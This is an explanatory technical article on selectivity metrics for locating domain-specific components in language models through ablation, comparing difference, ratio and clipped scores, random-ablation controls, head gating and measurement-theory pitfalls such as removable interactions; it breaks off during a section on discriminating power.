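# Selectivity metrics for finding domain-specific components in neural networks, and their pitfalls

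## Ablation damage and why a control set is subtracted

A selectivity metric measures how much more one part of a neural network matters for one kind of input than for others. Researchers use it to look for the parts that a language model depends on for arithmetic, computer code, or Chinese text. They remove a part while the model runs and measure how much performance drops on examples from the domain of interest, called the target set. They then measure the drop on examples from outside that domain, called the control set, and subtract it from the first drop. This difference is the part's selectivity, which many papers call specificity.

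### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe it as a channel that all the parts share: each part takes the stream as its input and adds its output back. If h is the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

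h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens in view, takes a weighted average of information from their positions and adds the result to the stream, so heads carry information from one place in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers), while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024.

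Single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, so many researchers instead study features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept. A feature is typically a direction in activation space. The component under test can be an attention head, a neuron, an MLP block or a learned feature.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can drop one term and let everything else run. The later layers then receive an altered stream, so their outputs change too. The measured effect combines the loss of the term itself with the resulting changes in later layers.

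### Ablation and damage

Ablation means removing a component from the network. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablate a head by setting its output to zero. Other researchers replace the output with an average or a value from another input. Ablation needs no retraining, and the experimenter can undo it immediately and move on to the next component.

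Damage is the score of the intact model minus the score of the ablated one on the same inputs:

damage = score(intact model) − score(ablated model)

The score may be accuracy. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact and 50% after an ablation, the damage is 30 percentage points. The score may also be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and damage of D nats multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct answer by e to the power −D. Damage of 0.69 nats therefore halves this mean, and damage of 0.10 nats lowers it by about a tenth.

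Log-probability can reveal changes that accuracy misses, because an answer counts as wrong only once another answer becomes more probable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the copying task, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. In the addition task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. It scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on addition. No ablation could lower the addition accuracy, and ablating a head could make the model much less confident in the copying task without changing any of its answers. The average log-probabilities were −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 nats for addition, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006, and both could still fall.

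Damage can also be negative, meaning that removing a component improves performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of them improved it. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) formulates a search for small sets of heads whose removal raises performance on a given task.

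### Components that every input needs

Ranking heads by how much their ablation reduces accuracy on arithmetic can pick out heads that the model needs for other tasks too. Bair and colleagues' search looks for the heads whose removal most reduces accuracy on the target task, and in some models it also returned heads that were not specific to that task. Ablating one of them, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the model's score by 81.3 points on mathematics, but also by 63.4 points on code and 37.9 on a group of general benchmarks. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over, and it answered every problem in one programming benchmark with the same function for testing prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out before they discuss specialization.

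These heads have generic importance, meaning that they contribute to performance on nearly all inputs. A handful of neurons can have it to an extreme degree. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked seven neurons in Llama 3.3 70B, and its scores fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks they tried, which covered mathematics, code, science, factual questions and instruction following. If they had tested only mathematics, the seven neurons would have appeared to be specialized for it.

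Even single weights can matter this much. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few weights that earlier work had singled out in OLMo-1B. The model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token in nats, rose by a factor of 3,663. But the effect is hard to predict from a weight's size. Zeroing weights chosen by magnitude in five other models had no measurable effect.

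Generic importance can also be milder, which makes it easier to overlook. Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on a second test set from a different domain, for both the translation model and the language model BERT. The damage from removing a head on one test set correlated with the damage on the other at more than 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Each model performed the same task on both test sets, so the correlation does not show that these heads matter for everything. But it does give reason to suspect that ranking heads by damage on one set partly ranks them by general importance.

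The damage from removing a set of components also does not divide neatly into a contribution from each one. In Llama 3.2 1B, Qin and colleagues found four neurons whose joint removal raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, or 11.4 nats of damage per token. Removing any one of the four did at most about 0.03 nats of damage, and removing any three did at most about 0.33. Removing a component alone can therefore do little damage on either the target or the control set, even when the component belongs to a group that the model cannot do without.

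### Subtracting the control

An experimenter might ablate two components separately and measure the damage in nats, using arithmetic as the target set and ordinary text as the control set.

| Component | Damage on arithmetic | Damage on ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A ranks first by a wide margin on target damage. But removing A hurts the model almost as much on ordinary text, so most of A's contribution to arithmetic seems to be one it makes on any input. B ranks first once the damage on ordinary text is subtracted. Removing A leaves the model with 61% of its former probability on correct arithmetic answers and 62% on ordinary text, while removing B leaves 82% and 99%. Subtracting damages in nats is equivalent to dividing one of these ratios by the other.

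The reasoning behind the subtraction is that damage on the target set has a generic part g and a specific part s, while damage on the control set has only the generic part:

(g + s) − g = s

Subtracting the control set's damage works if losing the generic contribution, g, reduces performance equally on both sets. If the target set is more sensitive to any disturbance, because its questions are longer or the model is less sure of them, some of g remains in the result and is counted as part of the domain-specific contribution, s.

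Subtracting the control can remove more than half of the measured damage. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports the log-probability damage from removing the top five heads for each of several families of questions, and uses the largest damage on any other family as the control. In a Llama model, removing the five heads for dates caused damage of 1.206 on their own family and 0.721 on the worst-hit other family, which leaves a selectivity of 0.485. Removing the five for digits caused less damage on their own family, 0.545, but only 0.014 on the worst-hit other family, so their selectivity is higher, at 0.531. The heads for facts had a control damage of −0.007, so their selectivity of 0.278 exceeds their target damage of 0.271.

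Huang reports that ablating the five heads with the largest effect on the copying task raised GPT-2 small's loss on that task by an average of 0.412 nats, measured on examples not used to select the heads. Subtracting the damage on sums left only 0.139 nats. About two thirds of the apparent copying effect therefore also appeared on sums, a task with no obvious connection to copying.

### Origins in lesion studies

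Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients. *Person, Population, Mechanism* recounts how the French surgeon Paul Broca, in 1861, described a man who had lost fluent speech after a stroke but still understood spoken language. Broca went on to find damage in the same region of the left frontal lobe in eight other patients who had been unable to speak. The first patient's preserved comprehension matters because a patient who had lost both abilities might simply have been very ill. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, consider the causal link between damage and deficit the main strength of lesion studies. They also note that the investigator did not make the lesion and so cannot rule out that the patient had other problems before it. Someone who ablates a network can rule this out because they still have the intact model.

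Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, argues that a lesion study needs to compare patients with healthy people, who correspond to the intact model in an ablation, and to include control tasks. A patient with temporal lobe epilepsy who does badly at learning a list of words may have a memory deficit, but poor attention, weak verbal fluency or depression could produce the same score, so the examiner has to test those as well. Even if one task is impaired and another spared, the spared task may simply be easier. Damasceno therefore prefers a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern.

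Some clinical scores include this kind of subtraction. In the Trail Making Test, patients join numbers in order in part A and alternate between numbers and letters in part B. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network*, a study of patients with focal brain lesions, subtracts the part A score from the part B score to remove general processing performance from its measure of cognitive control.

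Researchers applied the method to artificial networks well before transformers existed. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged small networks in 1991 and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in five language models of about a billion parameters and scored the resulting text for the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) takes a similar approach with groups of neurons and with experts, the specialized sub-networks that some models contain.

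### What the scores are for

People compute selectivity for different purposes, and a component that suits one may be useless for another. Researchers trying to explain a model use the score to decide which components to examine. Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B found two heads that an earlier study of arithmetic had already described. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Component B in the example would be a good lead for such research. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, instead remove the heads essential to a linguistic property and test how well the model still predicts text, to learn how useful that property is to the model.

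Removing a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous chemistry, requires large damage on the target as well as small damage elsewhere. Removing B would not be enough, because it leaves 82% of the probability on correct answers. Bair and colleagues tried their method on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but could not produce large drops in Llama 3.1 8B with any method.

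Other researchers want to know whether networks are modular, meaning that their work is divided among distinct parts. A single selective component is weak evidence for this, because modularity is a property of the whole network. Showing it requires finding selective components for many domains, each of which has little effect on the other domains when ablated.

### Selectivity of a probe

"Selectivity" also has an older meaning in the same literature that doesn't involve ablation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may show that the vectors contain the property, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random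 tag, the same at each occurrence, and training the probe to predict those tags. The probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity in their sense is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

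This usage is still current. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts a control probe's AUROC from the real probe's and calls the difference selectivity. AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two classes. Readers therefore have to check whether the experimenter subtracted a probe's success on meaningless labels or the damage that an ablation did to other inputs.

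Both measures share a weakness, since each relies on the control to capture only the nuisance. Li and colleagues tested this for probes by repeating the random-tag task on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters. If the task measured only the probe's ability to memorize, accuracy should have stayed about the same. For a probe with hidden layers, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, so the control score also depended on the model's vectors.

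## The formulas for selectivity

Bair and colleagues call a head task-specific if removing it substantially lowers performance on one task and has minimal impact on unrelated ones. A head can meet either condition without the other, so a full report of an ablation includes both effects. But ranking a thousand heads requires a single score for each head, and there are several ways to combine the two effects into one score.

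Let D(i,T) be the damage to task T from removing component i. T is the target task, U is any control task, and r is a component picked at random.

| Formula | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target minus mean control | D(i,T) − mean of D(i,U) over all U | How much more does the removal hurt the target than the average control task? |
| Target minus worst control | D(i,T) − largest D(i,U) | How much more does it hurt the target than the control task it hurts most? |
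| Ratio | D(i,T) / mean of D(i,U) | How concentrated is the damage on the target, whatever its size? |
| Damage net of a random ablation | D(i,T) − mean of D(r,T) over many r | Does the target need this component more than a random one? |

### Three components, three rankings

Suppose an experimenter removes three components, one at a time, and measures the damage in nats on a target task and two control tasks.

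| Component | Target | Control 1 | Control 2 | Target minus mean | Target minus worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 10 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.059 | **60** |

A ranks first if the experimenter subtracts the mean control damage from the target damage, B if they subtract the worst control damage, and C if they divide by the control damage instead. Removing A leaves the model with 37% of its former probability on correct target answers, but only 55% on the first control task. Removing B leaves 61% on the target and 95% on both controls. Removing C leaves 94% on the target and 99.9% on both controls, so it harms the controls least, but C contributes little to the target task. C might still be useful for studying the mechanism, but not for deleting the capability.

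Published results show the same disagreement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) disabled the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in four domains and averaged the effects over six models. Disabling language neurons reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, a ratio of 44.3. For formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and code, the reductions were 32.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of 10.6. Language neurons are about four times as selective by the ratio, but formal reasoning neurons have the larger difference (29 points against 20). Neurons for physical and social reasoning have almost the same ratio (3.9 and 4.0), but the difference is twice as large for physical reasoning.

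The choice between a difference and a ratio also affects how much of a model to remove. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to make models forget how to write code while keeping their ability to predict general text. They picked neurons by the ratio of their average activity on code to their average activity on general text. But they compared pruning methods by the largest difference, over 50 rounds of pruning, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when it had fallen by 20%. The difference between the drops doubled from 30 to 60 percentage points, while their ratio fell from 7 to 4. Stopping at the largest difference would therefore remove more of the model than stopping at the largest ratio.

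### Average control or worst control

Averaging damage over the control tasks makes the score depend on how many unaffected tasks the experimenter includes. Adding eight control tasks that A does not affect lowers A's mean control damage from 0.40 to 0.08 and raises its score from 0.60 to 0.92, but removing A still does 0.60 nats of damage to the first control task.

Subtracting the largest control damage avoids this dilution, but adding control tasks can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so scores from studies with different numbers of controls are not comparable. Measurement error also tends to lower the score, because the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that noise has increased. If a removal does equal damage to five control tasks, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest measurement will exceed the true damage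 by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports worst-control scores based on 25 questions per family. These scores include a pair of cases for which the difference and the ratio give opposite results.

| Heads removed from Llama | Target damage | Worst control damage | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five for dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 1.7 |
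| Top five for arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | 33 |

The date heads score three times as high on the difference, but their worst control damage is 60% of their target damage, against 3% for the arithmetic heads. Removing the date heads leaves 30% of the original probability on correct date answers and 49% on correct answers in the worst-hit other family. Removing the arithmetic heads leaves 85% on correct arithmetic answers and 99.5% in the worst-hit other family. A set of heads with large effects everywhere can score higher on the difference than a much more selective set because all its damages are larger.

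Quirke labels both sets "clean", but the labels do not follow either formula consistently. Llama's heads for clock times are also "clean", with a target damage of 0.763 and a worst control damage of 0.454. The heads for digits in a Mistral model are "broad", with a target damage of 0.543 and a worst control damage of 0.240. Yet the Mistral heads have a better ratio than the clock-time heads, and their difference of 0.303 is nearly twice that of Llama's "clean" arithmetic heads.

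A difference near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that removing the heads damaged both families about equally or damaged neither. Removing the top five arithmetic heads in the Mistral model did 0.951 nats of damage to arithmetic and 0.953 to another family, for a selectivity of −0.002.

### When the control improves

Negative damage on the control tasks raises the difference. Suppose the experimenter also removes a component D, which does 0.10 nats of damage to the target and improves both control tasks by 0.50. Subtracting the mean control gives

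0.10 − (−0.50) = 0.60

D now ties with A, and it beats B on the worst-control formula, where it also scores 0.60. Yet after D is removed, the model keeps 90% of the probability it gave to correct target answers. Five sixths of D's score comes from the improvement on the control tasks, so D mainly interferes with those tasks.

This inflation is small in Quirke's results, where Mistral's top five heads for facts have a target damage of 0.288 and a worst control damage of −0.028. But a search through many components for the highest difference will tend to select any that behave like D.

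One remedy is to clip negative damage, which means counting it as zero. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, do this in a score they call the Intervention Specificity Index:

index = max(0, ln(ΔT / (ΔG + 0.01)))

ΔT is the average drop on benchmarks from the target domain, and ΔG is the average drop on all the others. Each drop is a fraction of the intact model's accuracy, and negative drops are set to zero before averaging. D's control damage would then count as 0, so D's difference would fall from 0.60 to 0.10.

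In one experiment, Wang and colleagues disabled 1% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, choosing neurons that contributed consistently on code.

| Benchmark | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy after ablation (%) | Relative drop (%) | After clipping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code) | 82.28 | 3.17 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.54 | 1.22 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| MATH-500 | 94.40 | 85.41 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
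| AMC (mathematics) | 87.31 | 75.11 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.37 | 82.35 | −1.2 | 0 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.45 | 52.53 | −15.6 | 0 |

Clipping keeps the gain on science questions from cancelling most of the losses in mathematics. It raises the average control drop from 1.7% to 5.9% and lowers the index from 3.59 to 2.65, which better reflects the harm to mathematics.

However, clipping can hide side effects. Removing these neurons changed the science score by seven points, as well as affecting code and mathematics, but the index counts the science change as zero. An experimenter who wants every side effect to count against a component can instead use the absolute value of each control damage, which would give D a score of 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

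Clipping also introduces a bias. If a removal has no real effect on the control tasks, measurement errors will make some damages slightly positive and others slightly negative, and these cancel in a plain average. Clipping sets the negative ones to zero, so they no longer offset the positive ones. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the clipped values average about 0.4σ, so a harmless removal appears to do some harm. The bias is larger for small test sets because their measurement errors are larger.

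### Small denominators and pass marks

A ratio becomes unstable when the control damage is close to zero, which is the result an experimenter looking for selective components hopes for. C's ratio of 60 depends on a mean control damage of 0.001 nats. If that measurement could be off by 0.001 in either direction, the true ratio could be anything from 30 to infinity. The same error in B's control damage would move its ratio only between 9.8 and 10.2. For the language neurons of Han and colleagues, the ratio of 44.3 implies a control drop of about 0.46%. If that drop could be off by 0.25 percentage points in either direction, the true ratio could be anything from 29 to 97.

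*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives an extreme example from a comparison of two versions of GPT-2 small. Elimadi used gradients to estimate how much learned features contributed to two specific tasks and to ordinary text prediction. The estimates were around 0.01 for the tasks and 0.00000001 for ordinary text, a ratio of about a million. Elimadi called the ratio uninformative because the denominator was negligible in both versions. Subtraction would not have helped, because taking 0.00000001 from 0.01 leaves almost exactly 0.01. Elimadi instead disabled the features and measured how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifted.

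Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the ratio finite. Wang and colleagues add 0.01, and Pochinkov and Schoots also add a small constant. But the size of the constant can decide the ranking. With 0.01 added to each mean control damage, A scores 2.4, B 8.3 and C 5.5, so B overtakes C, as it does with any constant above about 0.006. The constant in effect sets the size below which the experimenter treats control damage as negligible. It therefore needs a justification in the units of the experiment, because a hundredth of a nat is a different quantity from a hundredth of the intact model's accuracy.

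Ratios also don't show the size of the effect, so two methods can get almost the same score when one destroys the model's accuracy and the other barely changes it. In another experiment on Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues disabled five MLP neurons per layer and compared several ways of choosing them. When they ranked neurons by a standard gradient method, accuracy on all six benchmarks fell to between 0.75% and 15.25%, and the index was 0.04. When they ranked neurons by average contribution divided by its standard deviation, accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points on any benchmark, and the index was 0.00.

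Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E3 — Selectivity*, part of an online set of criteria for interpretability research, suggests a ratio of at least 2 as a reasonable threshold. Dividing by A's mean control damage gives 2.5, which passes, but dividing by its worst control damage gives 1.7, which fails. C passes easily despite its tiny effect on the target. With the worst control as the denominator, Llama's "clean" date heads fail at 1.7 and Mistral's "broad" digit heads pass at 2.3.

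The rule does not work when control damage is negative. D's ratio is 0.10 / −0.50 = −0.2, and Mistral's heads for facts have a ratio of about −10, so both fail even though neither removal hurt any control task. Clipping control damage at zero would make both ratios infinite, so both would pass.

The guide also asks researchers to report the two effects behind the ratio and to choose a control task on which the intact model performs about as well as on the target. Readers need the two effects to tell B from C and to apply the two conditions in Bair and colleagues' definition separately. Requiring at least 0.30 nats of damage on the target and at most 0.10 on any control would select only B from the four components. These thresholds are arbitrary too, but they make explicit how large an effect has to be and how much side damage is acceptable.

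### Two comparisons under one name

A component may look selective because removing it lowers performance on the target task more than on other tasks, or because removing it lowers target performance more than removing other components does. Papers use words such as "specific" and "specialized" for both comparisons, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Case | Heads removed | Damage on arithmetic | Damage on ordinary text |
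|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile task | Selected | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| | Random | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Generic heads | Selected | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Random | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the fragile-task case, ablating the selected heads damages arithmetic five times as much as ordinary text. Ablating random heads does too, because arithmetic is sensitive to almost any disturbance. The difference between tasks is 0.40, but the difference between ablations is only 0.05. In the generic-heads case, ablating the selected heads does 0.48 nats more damage to arithmetic than ablating random heads, but it damages ordinary text as much as arithmetic.

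In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs (2025)*, the experimenters disabled 5,228 neurons that they had identified as important for grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer model. This changed the part of speech of the model's predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. The gap is good evidence that the identified neurons matter more than most for the predicted part of speech. It does not establish that they specialize in grammar, because disabling neurons that are important to the model's predictions in general could produce the same gap.

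Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, keep the comparisons apart. For each task they find a circuit, a set of components that the model appears to use for that task, and measure what they call its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / intact accuracy

The random control uses components from outside the circuit, matched in number and type, so a circuit of three heads and two MLP blocks is compared with the same number of each chosen at random. The paper's "specificity gap" also keeps the task fixed, but it replaces the random components with the circuits of other tasks. Another of the paper's tests keeps the components fixed and changes the task. Removing the components that belonged only to the addition circuit reduced the models' accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks.

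Han and colleagues also make both comparisons. A domain's neurons affect its own tasks far more than other domains' tasks, and those tasks depend far more on their own domain's neurons than on other domains' neurons. Experimenters who have all four damages can combine them:

[D(i,T) − D(i,U)] − [D(r,T) − D(r,U)]

This subtracts the selectivity of a random ablation from that of the selected one. It gives 0.04 in the fragile-task case and 0 in the generic-heads case, so neither set of heads still looks specialized.

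### Optimizing the contrast directly

All these formulas score a component, or a set of components, that someone has already chosen. An alternative is to search for the set that produces the largest contrast. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, attach an adjustable gate to every attention head. The gate multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0 removes the head and a gate of 0.5 halves its contribution. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to find the gates that minimize

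L(G) = −Σ log P(correct text | prompt, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(gate)

where G is the full set of gates. The first term is the model's loss on the task in nats. The second pushes gates toward 1 when λ is positive and toward 0 when it is negative, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the S-shaped logistic function, with its extreme values cut off.

Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ. One sign pushes the gates open and the other pushes them closed. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open in both fits, and interferes if its gate stays closed in both. If the gate opens or closes according to the sign of λ, the head is irrelevant to the task.

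The contrastive version uses one set of examples to retain and another to forget:

contrastive loss = L(G, retain) − L(G, forget)

Both terms contain the same penalty on the gates, so in the formula as printed the penalties cancel. What remains is the loss on the retained examples minus the loss on the forgotten ones. The intact model's losses are constants, so minimizing this quantity is equivalent to maximizing

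total damage on the forget set − total damage on the retain set

This is the target-minus-control difference, with the forget set as the target. Contrastive gating searches for the combination of gates that maximizes this difference. It adjusts all the heads together, so it can find groups of heads that matter jointly even when gating each one alone does little damage.

Nam and colleagues used it to separate two ways of prompting Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to do a task, such as forming plurals. One prompt format gave ten worked examples, and the other gave an instruction with a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. With plurals held out, gates fitted to forget instructions and retain examples cut accuracy from 98% to 0% on instruction prompts and only from 98% to 92% on example prompts. Gates fitted for the reverse cut accuracy from 98% to 0% on example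 prompts, but also from 98% to 21% on instruction prompts. The contrast was 92 points when examples were retained and 21 when instructions were. Across the six held-out tasks, accuracy on the retained format stayed robust in four tasks when that format was examples and in three when it was instructions.

Testing on a held-out task guards against gates that fit only the peculiarities of the other five. But like any difference, the objective can improve despite heavy damage to the retained set if the damage to the forgotten set is even heavier. The loss on the forgotten set has no upper limit, so the search can keep increasing it after accuracy has reached zero.

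A single gate is also harder to interpret than an ordinary ablation, because it describes a head's role in one working combination of heads, and another run may find a different combination that works as well. When Nam and colleagues refitted the non-contrastive version from ten random starts, 84% of heads appeared to help or interfere in at least one run. On a set of syntax tasks, no more than 1.5% of any model's heads helped in every run.

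## What measurement theory says about comparing two damages

Accuracy and loss measure a model's abilities only indirectly, and the same harm to an underlying ability can cause a large drop on one task and a small drop on another. An experimenter who subtracts one damage from another treats ten points lost on arithmetic as equal to ten points lost on ordinary text, even though the two drops may reflect different amounts of harm. Psychologists had this problem when they compared groups of people on pairs of tests, and they worked out which conclusions are still valid despite it.

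### Equal harm, unequal drops

A simple model of test performance makes the probability of a correct answer depend on a hidden quantity x, the ability a task requires minus the task's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Accuracy here is the logistic function of x, which is measured in logits. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens toward both ends, so the effect of losing one logit depends on the starting point. Losing one logit lowers accuracy by 23.1 points if x starts at 0 (from 50% to 26.9%), but by 7.2 points if x starts at 3 (from 95.3% to 88.1%).

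With the harder task as the target and the easier one as the control, the ablation has an apparent selectivity of 15.9 points, although it harmed both abilities equally. Swapping the tasks gives −15.9 points. Dividing the harder task's drop by the easier task's gives a ratio of 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2 that Mechanistic Validity suggests. Expressing each drop as a fraction of the intact accuracy widens the gap, with drops of 46% on the harder task and 7.5% on the easier one.

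Losses in nats have no upper limit, but the choice of units matters for them too. An ablation might raise the average loss by 0.1 nats on each of two sets of text, from 2.0 to 2.1 on one and from 4.0 to 4.1 on the other.

| Measure of damage | Set with loss 2.0 | Set with loss 4.0 | Set that looks more damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss, in nats | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| Increase in perplexity | 0.78 | 5.74 | Loss 4.0 |
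| Increase relative to intact loss | 5% | 2.5% | Loss 2.0 |
| Fall in geometric mean probability, in points | 1.29 | 0.17 | Loss 2.0 |

All four rows describe the same ablation. A researcher who reports perplexity would conclude that the component specializes in the harder text, and one who reports relative loss would conclude the opposite.

### Removable interactions

An experiment with one ablation and two tasks produces four scores, one for each task with the model intact and one for each with it ablated. Statisticians call the difference between the two tasks' drops in score an interaction. In 1978 the psychologist Geoff Loftus pointed out that many interactions are removable, meaning that they vanish when a researcher stretches some parts of the measuring scale and compresses others without changing the order of the scores.

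*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The effect of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if the driver measures time, but not if the driver measures speed.

An interaction is safe from such rescaling if the lines cross when plotted. If an ablation lowers the target score from 90 to 30 and the control score from 80 to 60, the target starts above the control and ends below it. Let f be any rescaling that preserves order. The target's drop is then

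f(90) − f(30) = [f(90) − f(80)] + [f(80) − f(60)] + [f(60) − f(30)]

The middle term is the control's drop, and the other two terms are positive, so the target's drop is larger on every such scale. If the target instead falls from 90 to 60 and the control from 50 to 40, the ranges don't overlap, and a scale that compresses high scores enough can make the drops equal.

Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for lines that touch without crossing. It includes the result many ablation experiments aim for, in which the target score falls and the control score stays exactly the same. Rescaling cannot turn no change into a change, so in theory it cannot remove this interaction. In practice, the experimenter has to show that the control damage is zero, and failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of that, especially if the control task is very easy or very hard.

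Psychologists rarely make these distinctions. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on aging and classified only four as nonremovable. They gave 100 students and academics a questionnaire about invented experiments, and four identified the removable interaction. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue.

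Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single right scale exists for comparing drops. Converting accuracies to logits may make two drops equal, but that doesn't make logits the true units of ability, and a more detailed theory may describe the same process on another scale. The logistic example therefore shows that equal harm can produce unequal drops in accuracy, but not how to convert a real model's accuracy into ability.

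Measurement theory allows interactions as statements about the observed scores. Someone who wants a model to fail an exam on dangerous chemistry can measure success in accuracy points, because the exam score is what matters to them. The problem arises when a researcher infers from those points that a component belongs to a chemistry ability.

For that inference, they recommend checking whether the pattern holds on several plausible scales and at several levels of performance. They also suggest giving both conditions the same starting score. If the target and control both start at 80%, and the target falls to 50% while the control falls to 70%, the target's drop includes the control's entire drop, so it stays larger under any rescaling applied to both.

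But two tasks may need two different rescalings. On a test without answer options, a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 80%. On a test with four options, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer needs to know only 73.3% to score 80%. If an ablation removes half of the knowledge behind each score, the first score falls to 40% and the second to 52.5%. The drops differ by 12.5 points, even though the starting scores and the proportion of knowledge lost were the same. Once each task has its own scale, a researcher can remove even a crossing interaction between a target and a control by stretching one scale and leaving the other alone.

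### Discriminating power

Clinical psychologists ran into the same problem when studying schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman recall in *This Week's Citation Classic* that in the early 1970s they were puzzled by how often the findings contradicted each other. They came to suspect that many apparent specific deficits came from the patients' general deficit. A group that is weaker at everything shows its largest deficit on the test with the most discriminating power, meaning the one that responds most strongly to differences in ability.

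They traced this property to a test's reliability and variance. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

true-score variance = reliability × variance of X

Two tests might measure the same ability, and patients might be half a standard deviation below healthy people in that ability. If true scores rise in proportion to ability, the expected gap on each test is half the standard deviation of its true scores among healthy people.

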